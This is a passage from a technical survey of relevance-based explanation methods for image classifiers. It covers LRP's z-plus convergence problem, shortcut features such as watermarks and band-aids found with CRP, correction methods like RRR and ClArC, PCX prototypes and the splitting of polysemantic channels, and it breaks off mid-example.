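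Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied this check to eight methods that, like LRP, pass relevance back by special rules instead of using the plain gradient. All except DeepLIFT produced heatmaps that hardly depended on the later layers. The problem is visible even without random weights. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Sixt and colleagues used LRP with the z-plus rule to compute two heatmaps of a VGG-16, one for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". The two heatmaps were practically identical. After both were scaled to the range from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371.

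The reason lies in repeated multiplication. One backward step through a layer multiplies the list of relevances by a matrix $Z_l$, in which each column holds the shares that one upper neuron gives to the neurons below it. The heatmap is the result of the whole chain:

$$\mathbf{R}^0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ contains the score of the chosen class and zeros for all others. Under z-plus, no share is negative and each column adds up to 1. Multiplying by another such matrix replaces the columns of the product with weighted averages of the old ones, which can only bring them closer together.

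Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same shares:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we start with 1 point of relevance for class A, $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$, the relevance after one layer is $(0.75, 0.25)$. If we start with class B, $\mathbf{v} = (0, 1)$, it is $(0.25, 0.75)$. After ten layers, the results are $(0.5005, 0.4995)$ and $(0.4995, 0.5005)$, which are so close that nobody could tell by looking at a heatmap which class it was for.

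Sixt and colleagues prove the general result. Under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $\mathbf{c}\boldsymbol{\gamma}^T$. Multiplying it by any starting vector gives

$$\mathbf{c}\boldsymbol{\gamma}^T \mathbf{v} = (\boldsymbol{\gamma}^T \mathbf{v})\, \mathbf{c}$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the chosen class affects only the strength of the map, while $\mathbf{c}$ determines its pattern. Most software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the difference in strength too.

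Negative shares can prevent this. If the shares in the example were 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 0.75 and 0.25, the relevance after ten layers would be $(512.5, -511.5)$ for class A and $(-511.5, 512.5)$ for class B. The classes are easy to tell apart, but the numbers are far too large for a score of 1. Sixt and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in real networks. The basic LRP rule doesn't converge, because it equals input times gradient. The alpha-beta rule avoids convergence only if negative contributions get a large enough weight, and its heatmaps are then noisy. With the usual setting, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, it still converges.

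The theorem describes an infinite chain, but real networks have a limited number of layers. Convolutions also slow convergence, since each one mixes only neighbouring positions. A heatmap can therefore still show where a feature is long after it has lost the details of which upper neuron the relevance came from. Sixt and colleagues nevertheless found considerable convergence in a ResNet-50, even with a composite of several LRP rules.

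### What this means for hidden channels

Sixt and colleagues studied heatmaps, but their argument extends to CRP because a mask only sets some entries in the chain to zero. The convergence depends on how many z-plus layers the relevance has passed through. The channel scores in features.28 are computed before the relevance passes through any, so the argument does not apply to the best-known results of the flipping experiment. Relevance that reaches the channels of features.0 has passed through twelve such layers, and the ranking of those channels may be nearly the same for every class.

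Channel flipping might not expose this. A detector for common edges helps the network recognise almost anything, so zeroing it lowers the confidence in the predicted class even if the ranking has nothing to do with that class. A more informative test would rank the channels of features.0 for the runner-up class and flip them in that order. If the confidence in the predicted class fell just as fast, the original ranking would contain little information about that class.

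The z-plus rule is more likely to affect the heatmaps for single channels than the scores. A conditional heatmap for features.28 starts with a sound total, but the relevance then passes down through twelve z-plus layers to reach the pixels. Two channels that are active in the same place may therefore end up with similar maps, whatever they encode. This could be one reason why the maps of four channels all marked the koala's face, although the channels may all have responded to it. Using z-plus in the convolutional layers thus makes heatmaps less noisy but somewhat worse at separating concepts.

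### The case against the sanity check

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test is a poor way to rank explanation methods. They agree that an explanation should depend on the network's weights, but argue that a method can fail the test for other reasons. Two of them, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, also helped to develop CRP.

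Their first target is the measure that researchers use to compare heatmaps, the structural similarity index or SSIM. It contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. Low similarity counts as success. With variances of 1 and $C = 0.01$, a covariance of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.50, while a covariance of 0 gives 0.005. A method that printed random dots would have a covariance of about zero and pass with an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient methods have an advantage in the test that has nothing to do with how well they explain the network.

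The other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no upper layer can, trained or random, so a correct heatmap must show zero there before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised the layers of a VGG-16 above layer 12 and found that the surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish stayed relevant. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because the skip connections carry most of the signal past it. A faithful heatmap should look much the same after such a small change.

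They also show that a channel with large activations will probably contribute strongly to the output even when the weights above it are random. This is a good defence of LRP's heatmaps, but it also means that part of a channel's high rank in CRP may be due to the size of its activation, and would persist if the network above it had learned nothing. A flipping curve for channels ranked by activation would show how much the relevance adds.

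Binder and colleagues prefer tests that alter the image. They blurred patches of photographs, starting with the most relevant, and found that several variants of LRP predicted the effect on the output much better than the gradient, input times gradient or Integrated Gradients. But Guided Backpropagation also beat these gradient methods, and Sixt and colleagues had found that its heatmaps stay identical when the last layer is randomized. A method can evidently do well on such tests by finding the main object, because blurring a dog lowers the score for "dog" whether or not the heatmap was specific to dogs.

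The reply succeeds against using SSIM scores to rank methods. It doesn't refute the algebra of z-plus, and the nearly identical maps for the cat and the dog don't involve random weights. In their own VGG-16 example, Binder and colleagues used the gamma rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the fully connected layers. The gamma rule favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones, so this combination allows the negative shares that z-plus excludes. People who use CRP can make the same change, since masking works with any rule, but they would have to check their reference images and channel rankings again.

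The disagreement continued in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), which repeats the charge that methods with modified rules often give nearly identical pictures when the weights are random, but grants that they have helped uncover spurious correlations. It proposes that these pictures show which information from the input the network used, and are not scores for individual inputs. If so, a conditional heatmap can still point to the correct part of a bird, but it would be wrong to say that a pixel accounts for 0.3 points of the class score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also links modified rules with failed sanity checks, though its example is Guided Backpropagation, not LRP.

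The removal tests by Xiong and colleagues are more direct evidence about hidden channels than any heatmap comparison. However, relevance accounted for only about 28% of the variation in interactions between pairs of VGG-16 channels.

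## Watermarks in the "safe" class: finding and testing a learned shortcut

A network can learn to recognise an object by something that isn't part of it. If many photographs of one class carry the same watermark, detecting the watermark lowers the training error. A test on images from the same source won't expose the problem, because those images carry the watermark too. Researchers call such a property a shortcut feature, or a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated cues. Achtibat and colleagues found one in ImageNet's "safe" class (the metal box for valuables) and used CRP to trace it from a single photograph to several other classes.

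### From a band in the heatmap to lettering

The network, a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, classifies the photograph correctly. The heatmap marks a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where there is a faint white watermark. A viewer who missed the watermark could easily mistake the band for part of the safe's door.

Achtibat and colleagues marked the band as a region and ranked the channels of features.30, the tenth of the network's thirteen convolutional layers, by their relevance there. Channels 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486 came out on top. (One passage in the supplement puts 454 first and omits 483, so the exact order is uncertain.)

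The ActMax images for these channels show various kinds of white strokes and nothing that suggests watermarks. From those images alone, the finding would look harmless, since a safe has bright edges and a dial with white markings. The RelMax images, however, show white strokes in written characters. As with channel 350 and its reptile skin, these channels respond most strongly to a broader pattern than the one the network uses them to detect.

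### Does the prediction depend on the watermark?

To find out how much the watermark mattered, Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant channels for the band to zero, one after another, and recorded the confidence in the four leading classes. The confidence in "safe" fell, but the network still classified the photograph correctly from other evidence. Zeroing the bare-skin channels for "swimming trunks" had weakened that prediction more.

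They take the result as confirmation that the network works properly on safes without watermarks, but one photograph is weak evidence for that. Some of the 492 channels left on, out of 512 in features.30, may also have responded to the lettering, in which case the experiment understates the watermark's effect. It could also overstate the effect, because zeroing a channel removes its response to white strokes everywhere in the picture, including any on the safe itself. Retouching the watermark out of many photographs of safes and counting the changed predictions would avoid both problems.

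### The inverse search

After tracing a prediction back to the channels behind it, Achtibat and colleagues looked for other predictions that channel 361 contributes to. For each of the classes in which the channel has the most relevance, they took the top images from RelMax's list for that class and computed heatmaps conditioned on the class and on channel 361.

Besides "safe", the leading classes included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". These objects have little in common, but their top photographs carry similar watermarks in a thin white font, and the heatmaps highlight the letters. The network had learned one shortcut for several classes. The watermarks are so faint that Achtibat and colleagues had to mark them with arrows in their figure, and this faintness may explain why nobody removed the pictures when the dataset was put together.

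The results also included the classes "puma" and "spider web". Those photographs have no watermark, and the heatmaps highlight the puma's whiskers and the threads of the web. These are thin white lines, and they are good reasons for the classification.

The search needs no labels for watermarks and no prior suspicion about mops, but it finds only what channel 361 responds to. The network may use channels 203 and 454 for a different set of classes, and the search can miss a class in which watermarks are common but have little effect on the score. It also returns only the top of a ranking, so it does not show how many photographs of mops carry a watermark or how often the network would fail without it. A person still has to look at the pictures and judge whether the network has a good reason for its prediction, as whiskers are for "puma" and letters are not for "mop".

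### Why deleting the channel would do harm

Achtibat and colleagues advise against pruning channel 361, because that would remove a legitimate feature along with the shortcut. For example, if the channel responds to lettering in one photograph by adding 1.5 points to the score for "safe", and to whiskers in another by adding 2 points to the score for "puma", deleting it removes both contributions. They suggest correcting only the affected classes instead.

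Correcting the network for only the class "safe" is hard because no single weight connects channel 361 with that class. The channel's output passes through three more convolutional layers and the fully connected layers, where it mixes with the output of hundreds of other channels. The correction has to change how the later layers respond to this combination, which usually requires more training.

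### Band-aids in photographs of moles

A shortcut can do more damage in medicine. ISIC 2019 is a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, many of which show colourful band-aids next to the lesion. Achtibat and colleagues used this collection to train the VGG-16 for their band-aid experiment. In the photograph they examined, the most relevant channel in layer features.28 was channel 248, which responds to band-aids, and the most relevant channel in the first layer, features.0, was channel 12, which responds to yellow.

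The blending follows a simple formula. If $\mathbf{Z}_p$ are the activations for a photograph with a band-aid, $\mathbf{Z}_m$ those for one without, and $\mathbf{M}_p$ is a mask with ones where the band-aid is and zeros elsewhere, the network continues its computation with

$$\mathbf{Z}_m(\alpha) = \mathbf{Z}_m + \alpha\, \mathbf{M}_p \circ (\mathbf{Z}_p - \mathbf{Z}_m)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means position-by-position multiplication. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ the band-aid's activations completely replace the originals within the mask. At $\alpha = 0.5$, activations of 0.2 in one photograph and 3.0 in the other average to 1.6.

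The score for the benign mole rose, while the score for class 0 fell the most. Class 0 is melanoma, going by the order in which Achtibat and colleagues list the classes, so a band-aid beside a melanoma would push this network towards the harmless diagnosis. Channel 248 and two other band-aid channels, 506 and 331, gained relevance.

They also pasted the band-aid into features.0 and features.10, and the score for the mole generally rose. In one photograph shown in detail, the class scores changed more when the insertion was closer to the input. The shortcut therefore involves more than one layer, and a repair that targets a single late channel could leave other routes for the same information.

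The best evidence that the network uses band-aids is that replacing them with plain skin raised the melanoma score. Inserting band-aids lowered the score, but this is weaker evidence because pasting activations into a region also deletes what was there. If the mask overlapped the lesion, part of the drop came from lost evidence of melanoma.

### A cycle of finding and correcting

Achtibat and colleagues diagnosed these shortcuts but didn't retrain the networks. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, turned diagnosis and repair into one procedure. Most of them also worked on CRP, and they used two of the same ingredients, the skin photographs and VGG-16. The procedure has four steps, which the user repeats until no more shortcuts turn up:

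1. Find a suspicious feature.
2. Label the images that contain it, and locate it within them.
3. Change the network so that it relies less on the feature.
4. Measure what the change achieved.

Pahde and colleagues offer two options for the first step. One is to go through the RelMax images and heatmaps of a network's channels, as in the "safe" case. The other is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which the 2019 paper on Clever Hans predictors introduced. SpRAy computes LRP relevances for many images and clusters the images by how similar their relevances are. A small, isolated cluster often consists of images that the network handled with a special strategy, such as relying on a copyright tag.

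SpRAy and CRP both revealed the band-aids, but only CRP revealed a shortcut in networks that estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists place a small lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. The dataset's creators scaled all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand, and the networks had learned to use its relative size as a clue to age. SpRAy produced no cluster for this, probably because clusters stand out when the network treats a minority of the images differently, while the letter influenced its estimates more generally. In this one case, looking at channels revealed a systematic error that a search for outliers missed.

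The second step begins with example images. The top reference images of the band-aid channel provide a first set of photographs with band-aids, so nobody has to label the whole collection. As in TCAV, a linear classifier then supplies a direction $\mathbf{h}_l$ for band-aids in layer $l$. To locate the feature in an image, Pahde and colleagues start LRP in that layer with

$$\mathbf{R}_l(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{a}_l(\mathbf{x}) \circ \mathbf{h}_l$$

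With activations $(3, 1)$ and direction $(0.8, -0.2)$, the starting relevances are $2.4$ and $-0.2$. Their sum, 2.2, is the linear classifier's output without its constant, so the heatmap explains why the classifier detected a band-aid. A threshold turns the heatmap into a mask. CRP starts from a chosen channel and a class score, whereas this heatmap may draw on every channel in the layer and does not involve a diagnosis.

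*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends this step because the first set of labels is usually incomplete. It scores all images still labeled clean on how strongly they point in the direction of the shortcut, uses the scores to find images the first round missed, and computes a new direction from the improved labels.

### Three ways to change the network

For the third step, Pahde and colleagues compared existing correction methods. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) adds a penalty to the training objective if the class score reacts to pixels inside the mask. In their version, the penalty is

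$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}} = \frac{|\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f| \cdot \mathbf{M}}{\|\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f\|\, \|\mathbf{M}\|}$$

where $|\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f|$ holds the size of the score's gradient at each pixel and $\mathbf{M}$ is the mask. Take two pixels, with the first inside the mask and gradients of size 3 and 4. The penalty is 3/5, or 0.6. If training reduces the first gradient to 1, it drops to about 0.24. Halving both gradients would leave it at 0.6, so the network can't lower the penalty just by becoming less sensitive to everything.

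CDEP also penalises importance inside the mask, but uses a different measure of importance, computed during the forward pass. The ClArC methods use the direction $\mathbf{h}_l$ instead of a mask. Augmentive ClArC (a-ClArC) adds the shortcut to the activations of all images during a short retraining, so that its presence no longer distinguishes one class from another. Projective ClArC (p-ClArC) suppresses the direction when the network is in use and requires no retraining.

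Besides the shortcuts that the datasets already contained, Pahde and colleagues planted one themselves. They wrote the words "Clever Hans" into 10% of the melanoma photographs, and into half of the X-rays from the youngest age group. They retrained only the fully connected layers at the end of each network, for ten passes through the data. For the fourth step, they added the shortcut to test images of all classes and compared the accuracy on this poisoned test set with the accuracy on the original one. They also measured what share of the relevance fell on the shortcut. Some of the results for skin lesions, in per cent:

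| Network and shortcut | Correction | Relevance on shortcut | Accuracy, poisoned | Accuracy, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, band-aid | none | 45.5 | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| | RRR | 14.3 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| VGG-16, planted text | none | 76.3 | 19.1 | 86.9 |
| | RRR | 12.0 | 32.4 | 85.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, planted text | none | 63.9 | 30.2 | 90.8 |
| | RRR | 24.6 | 65.9 | 89.8 |
| | a-ClArC | 65.6 | 79.4 | 87.3 |

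A shortcut can go unnoticed in ordinary testing. The uncorrected VGG-16 classified 86.9% of the original test images correctly, but only 19.1% once every image contained the planted text. RRR was the most consistent correction method, but it didn't fix this network. Pahde and colleagues suspect that the text's signal was too strong to correct by changing only the last layers.

With band-aids, RRR raised accuracy on the poisoned images by only about 3 points and lowered it on the original ones by about 2. Part of the remaining gap between the two test sets may not be due to shortcuts, since a pasted band-aid can cover the lesion.

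The last row of the table makes it harder to trust heatmaps as a check on a repair. After a-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0 classified 79.4% of the poisoned images correctly, up from 30.2%, yet the share of relevance on the text rose slightly. Pahde and colleagues suggest that ClArC encourages the network to develop other strategies without penalising its use of the shortcut. It may also matter that relevance explains the score of only one class at a time. If the text now adds 2 points to every class, scores of 5 and 3 become 7 and 5. The decision stays the same, but the text still receives relevance because it raised the score.

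The VGG-16 with the planted text has the opposite mismatch. RRR cut the relevance on the text from 76.3% to 12.0%, but two thirds of the poisoned images still got the wrong label. RRR trains the network to look less sensitive in the region where relevance is measured, so low relevance after RRR is weaker evidence than low relevance in a network without this training. Accuracy on altered images is the safer measure in both cases.

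Pahde and colleagues also ran the full cycle three times on VGG-16, correcting for pen marks on the skin, then band-aids, then rulers. They left the earlier penalties in place to keep the network from relearning an earlier shortcut. The share of relevance fell from 18.4% to 14.6% for pen marks, from 45.5% to 15.7% for band-aids, and from 24.2% to 8.5% for rulers. Accuracy on the original test set barely changed, from 80.1% to 79.9%. The first round targeted only the pen marks but also lowered the figure for band-aids to 35.0%, so the features evidently share some of their representation in the network. The reference images for the pen marks also suggest this.

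### When the shortcut is the normal case

Inspecting hundreds of channels by hand takes time, and it doesn't tell the user whether the next prediction is sound. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, 2023) tried to automate that check with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). The method describes how a network normally arrives at a class and measures how far a new prediction departs from that pattern.

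PCX represents each prediction by a list $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ that holds the relevance of every channel in one layer. It collects these lists for all training images of a class and looks for groups among them. The model for class $k$ is a mixture of Gaussian distributions:

$$p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu}) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k)$$

Each Gaussian stands for one typical way of recognising the class, which Dreyer and colleagues call a prototype. Its centre $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k$ contains the typical relevance of each channel, the matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_i^k$ describes how these relevances vary, individually and together, and the weight $\lambda_i^k$ measures how common the prototype is. A new prediction with a low $\log p^k(\boldsymbol{\nu})$ is unusual for its class. The difference $\boldsymbol{\nu} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^k$ shows which channels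 were more or less relevant than usual. CRP heatmaps and RelMax images show what those channels encode.

Dreyer and colleagues use a photograph of a flamingo in which water had more relevance than in the prototype and the colour red had less. Suppose the prototype has 0.30 for red and 0.10 for water, and the new photograph has 0.12 and 0.35. Water differs by 0.25 and red by only 0.18. But if the standard deviation is 0.05 for red and 0.10 for water, red is 3.6 standard deviations from its usual value and water is 2.5, so the low relevance of red is more unusual.

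The class "carton" shows what the method can find and how it might mislead. The most relevant concept in its prototype is a gray watermark in Chinese characters that covers whole images. A photograph of a carton with this watermark therefore counts as ordinary, and a warning system based on $\log p^k$ would not flag it. The same would apply to the letter "L" on the X-rays. Dreyer and colleagues recognise this and recommend inspecting the prototypes before relying on them. With only a few prototypes per class, this is at least far quicker than reading hundreds of channels.

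The outliers in the same class included a cluster of photographs of cats sitting in cartons. Features of cats raised the network's confidence in "carton". If the user asks for more prototypes, the cat photographs get their own prototype and are no longer outliers, so which images count as outliers depends partly on how many prototypes the user chooses. Prototypes for other classes revealed labelling errors, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car". They also revealed further shortcuts, such as using tennis balls to recognise dogs and fences to recognise white wolves.

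### Relevance against activation

PCX could equally well use activations, so Dreyer and colleagues compared the two. They took groups of eight related animal classes, such as cats, and tested whether the method could assign new predictions to the right class ("coverage") and recognise images from other classes in the group as outliers. Guessing would give 12.5 for coverage and 50 for outlier detection. The averages over several layers, for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 in that order, were:

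| Contents of the list | Coverage | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|
| LRP relevance, epsilon rule | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 |
| Input times gradient | 56.2, 66.3, 50.8 | 70.4, 78.3, 72.9 |
| LRP relevance, composite of rules | 42.3, 56.5, 50.2 | 65.6, 73.3, 68.2 |
| Mean activation | 24.8, 41.6, 36.1 | 55.8, 60.8, 60.2 |

Relevance separates the classes much better than activation does, partly because relevance is defined with respect to a particular class's score and activation isn't. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the gradient does as well as the epsilon rule, which is expected because the two are nearly identical in ReLU networks. Their results differ for EfficientNet, which uses a smoother function in place of ReLU.

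The composite did worse than the epsilon rule on all three networks. It may have used z-plus in the convolutional layers, as the composite for the bird photograph did. If so, the result fits the argument by Sixt and colleagues that z-plus gradually erases the difference between classes. The rules that give the cleanest heatmaps are evidently not the best for telling strategies apart. Dreyer and colleagues used the epsilon rule for their prototypes.

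In one test, the researchers removed the channels that a prototype ranked highest and measured the fall in the class score. Ranking by relevance had only a small advantage over ranking by activation. The epsilon rule scored 12.2, 14.2 and 7.4, against 11.9, 12.5 and 6.3 for maximum activation. This margin is smaller than the classification results might suggest.

Dreyer and colleagues also tested PCX on pictures unrelated to a network's task. They measured how often a method rates an unrelated picture as more unusual than a familiar one. For networks trained on birds, PCX averaged 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for using the network's confidence. For networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, an existing method called Energy did slightly better. In one failure, a VGG-16 classified a blurred picture as a "Windsor tie", and PCX did not flag it as unusual because many training images for that class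 have a low resolution and the network had learned to use blur as evidence of a tie.

The method needs a lot of data. With 512 channels, each Gaussian's covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so dividing them among eight prototypes leaves roughly 160 images each. That is fewer than the number of channels, so the matrix can't be inverted without a further assumption. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates become unstable when data are scarce.

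### Corrections with eight counterexamples

Medical data are often scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods from several research communities with little data. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images in one or both classes. For instance, smiling faces usually had a bold watermark and other faces a faint one. Other shortcuts were a person's gender for recognising blond hair, the colour cast of a hospital's tissue images for recognising cancer, and the size of ovarian follicles for determining their stage of development.

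Only eight training images in each minority group broke the pattern. In the version with a bias in both classes, the network trained on the smiling faces classified 94.0% of the validation images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of all combinations, its accuracy was 51.3%, hardly better than chance.

Delzer and Bender applied five methods to the same biased networks. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small balanced subset. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the network does worst. The third method was p-ClArC, and the fourth was RR-ClArC, a newer, related method that penalises sensitivity to the shortcut's direction during retraining. The fifth, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), alters images until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed, and if it hasn't, the altered image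 is added to the training data with its original label.

The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The last column is the mean over all nine dataset versions, calculated from their results.

| Method | Needs labels for the shortcut | Smiling faces, bias in both classes | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.3 | 64.7 |
| DFR | yes | 57.5 | 68.8 |
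| Group DRO | yes | 56.3 | 71.3 |
| p-ClArC | yes | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| RR-ClArC | yes | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| CFKD | no | 79.6 | 84.1 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine, and the three methods based on explanations did better on average than the other two. The comparison slightly favours CFKD. The teacher was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on unbiased data to stand in for a human expert, and Bender helped develop CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because its balanced subset usually contained just 32 images, all of which the network had already seen. Settings were hard to choose for every method that relied on group accuracy, because a minority group had only two validation images and its accuracy could only be 0, 50 or 100%.

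RR-ClArC is the closest of these methods to the correction needed for channel 361. The user can switch off its penalty for chosen classes, and so could in principle retrain the network on safes without applying the penalty to pumas, whereas P-ClArC applies the same projection to every class. The study doesn't show how well a selective correction works, because all its tasks have only two classes.

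CRP had a small part in the study. The results in the table assume that somebody knows which images contain the shortcut. To see what happens without this knowledge, Delzer and Bender computed relevances with CRP's software and passed them to SpRAy, which was supposed to sort the images into groups. Pahde and colleagues had found the letter "L" by studying channels through reference images. Delzer and Bender did not do this, so their experiment tests CRP's relevances as input for clustering, not its explanations.

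The clustering often failed. For four of the nine versions, including both blond-hair versions and the smiling-face version in the table, Delzer and Bender report no corrections based on SpRAy's groups. Gender involves many facial features and leaves no simple pattern in the relevances, and a group of eight images is hard to spot among 800. Even some of the usable groupings took a long search through layers and settings, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut would have found them.

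## Laptop keys and remote-control buttons: when a concept is not one channel

Most CRP explanations give each channel one heatmap, one set of example images and one name. Achtibat and colleagues call it a simplification to treat each channel as exactly one concept. Several channels may encode the same concept, or one channel may encode several, as channel 350 seems to do with cars and reptile skin.

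Either failure can mislead someone who reads a ranked list of channels. If four channels share a concept and each has 2% of the relevance, the concept has 8% in total, but each of them ranks below a channel with 3%. If the channel with 3% responds to two concepts, the list doesn't show which concept that relevance belongs to.

### Four channels for buttons

Achtibat and colleagues found a group of similar channels in features.40, the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. Their reference images show typewriter and laptop keys, telephone keys, the buttons of remote controls, dials on machines and, less obviously, roof shingles photographed at an angle. The common theme is something like "button" or "small tile". The researchers examined channels 7, 94, 357 and 446 more closely.

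The group came out of a similarity measure based on activations. For channel $q$, take its $k$ reference images, run each one uncropped through the network, and list the activations of $q$ at all positions as $\mathbf{z}_m^q$, where $m$ numbers the images. Do the same for another channel $p$ on the same images. The average cosine between the two lists is

$$\cos(\phi)_{qp} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{\mathbf{z}_m^q \cdot \mathbf{z}_m^p}{\|\mathbf{z}_m^q\|\, \|\mathbf{z}_m^p\|}$$

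The result may change if we start from the reference images of $p$ instead, so the final similarity is the mean of both versions:

$$\rho_{qp} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos(\phi)_{qp} + \cos(\phi)_{pq}\right)$$

Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. Achtibat and colleagues turn it into a distance, $1 - \rho$, and use t-SNE to plot the channels on a plane, with similar channels close together.

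Suppose an image has three positions, and two channels have the activations $(4, 3, 0)$ and $(3, 4, 0)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.96. A channel that is active only at the third position has a cosine of 0 with both. Doubling all the activations of one channel doesn't change these values, because the cosine ignores overall strength. The measure depends only on where channels are active and in what proportions, so a channel for the colour of a button and a channel for its shape could also have a high cosine. It is useless in a fully connected layer, where each neuron has a single value, because any two positive numbers have a cosine of 1.

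### What relevance adds

With four channels this similar, it is tempting to merge them into one "button" concept and shorten the explanation. Achtibat and colleagues first checked whether the channels encode the concept jointly, duplicate one another, or help the network to tell classes apart. They took a photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop, and compared the activations with the heatmaps for the correct class. All four channels responded to the buttons, but their relevance differed:

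| Channel | Reference images | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons and dials | positive | negative |
| 357 | keyboard layouts | negative | positive |
| 446 | round and angular keys | none | none or weakly negative |

Channel 446 is highly relevant for a third class, "typewriter keyboard". The network evidently uses small differences between the channels to distinguish between kinds of device.

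Opposite signs are possible because relevance also depends on the layers above. For example, consider the two channels from before, with activations $(4, 3, 0)$ and $(3, 4, 0)$. If the score for "remote control" is the sum of the first channel's activations minus the sum of the second's, the channels have relevances of 7 and −7, even though their similarity is 0.96. Merging them would give a total relevance of zero, wrongly suggesting that buttons did not matter.

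Similar activation therefore shows that channels respond to the same places in the images compared, but not that later layers use them in the same way. Similar relevance would not prove that two channels are redundant either, because only removing one can show whether the network still works without it. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the pattern with one photograph per class, so it is unclear how many clusters in a layer behave like this one.

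The signs also depend on the LRP rules. With the z-plus rule in the fully connected layers, channel 357 could not have counted against "remote control".

### Testing a whole group

Statistical tests can also miss redundant channels. If channels 7 and 94 always rose and fell together, each would add nothing once the other was known, so testing one channel at a time would miss both. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) proposes a procedure called CUTTIE, which tests groups of channels instead. It arranges a layer's channels in a tree, grouping those with strongly correlated activations (or CRP relevances) on the same branch. Starting with the whole layer, it tests whether each branch carries information about the measured outcome that the rest of the layer lacks, and tests the smaller branches within it only if it passes.

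Each test has to be stricter when the group is smaller. With $M$ channels in the layer, a group $C$ with p-value $p_C$ passes if

$$p_C \cdot \frac{M}{|C|} \le \alpha$$

For a layer of 512 channels and $\alpha = 0.05$, a single channel needs a p-value below about 0.0001, and a group of four needs one below about 0.0004. If the individual tests are valid, the chance of one or more false findings in the whole tree is at most 5%, a guarantee CRP's rankings don't offer. The researchers tried the procedure on simulated data and on a network that reads DNA, so we don't know how it would divide a layer of VGG-16. It also doesn't label the groups it finds, so people still need heatmaps to see what the groups encode.

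### Splitting a channel by what feeds it

When a single channel serves several purposes, the task is to split it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start from the assumption that each purpose has its own circuit, meaning its own set of lower-layer channels that feed the mixed channel. One of their examples is a channel that responds both to hairy dogs and to mazes. The procedure for a channel $k$ has four steps:

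1. Collect the 100 images that activate the channel most strongly.
2. For each image, calculate how much every channel $i$ in the layer below contributed to that activation.
3. Group the resulting lists of contributions with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The centre of each cluster represents one "virtual neuron".
4. For a new image, calculate the list of contributions and assign it to the nearest centre.

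The contribution in the second step is

$$R_i = A_i\, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

where $A_i$ and $A_k$ are activations. In a ReLU network this is the basic LRP rule, with the backward pass starting at the channel instead of a class score.

An invented example shows why contributions group the images better than activations do. Let the channel add up a fur detector and a line detector in the layer below and ignore a sky detector:

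| Image | Activations (fur, lines, sky) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Dog under a blue sky | (4, 0, 6) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Maze under a blue sky | (0, 4, 6) | (0, 4, 0) |

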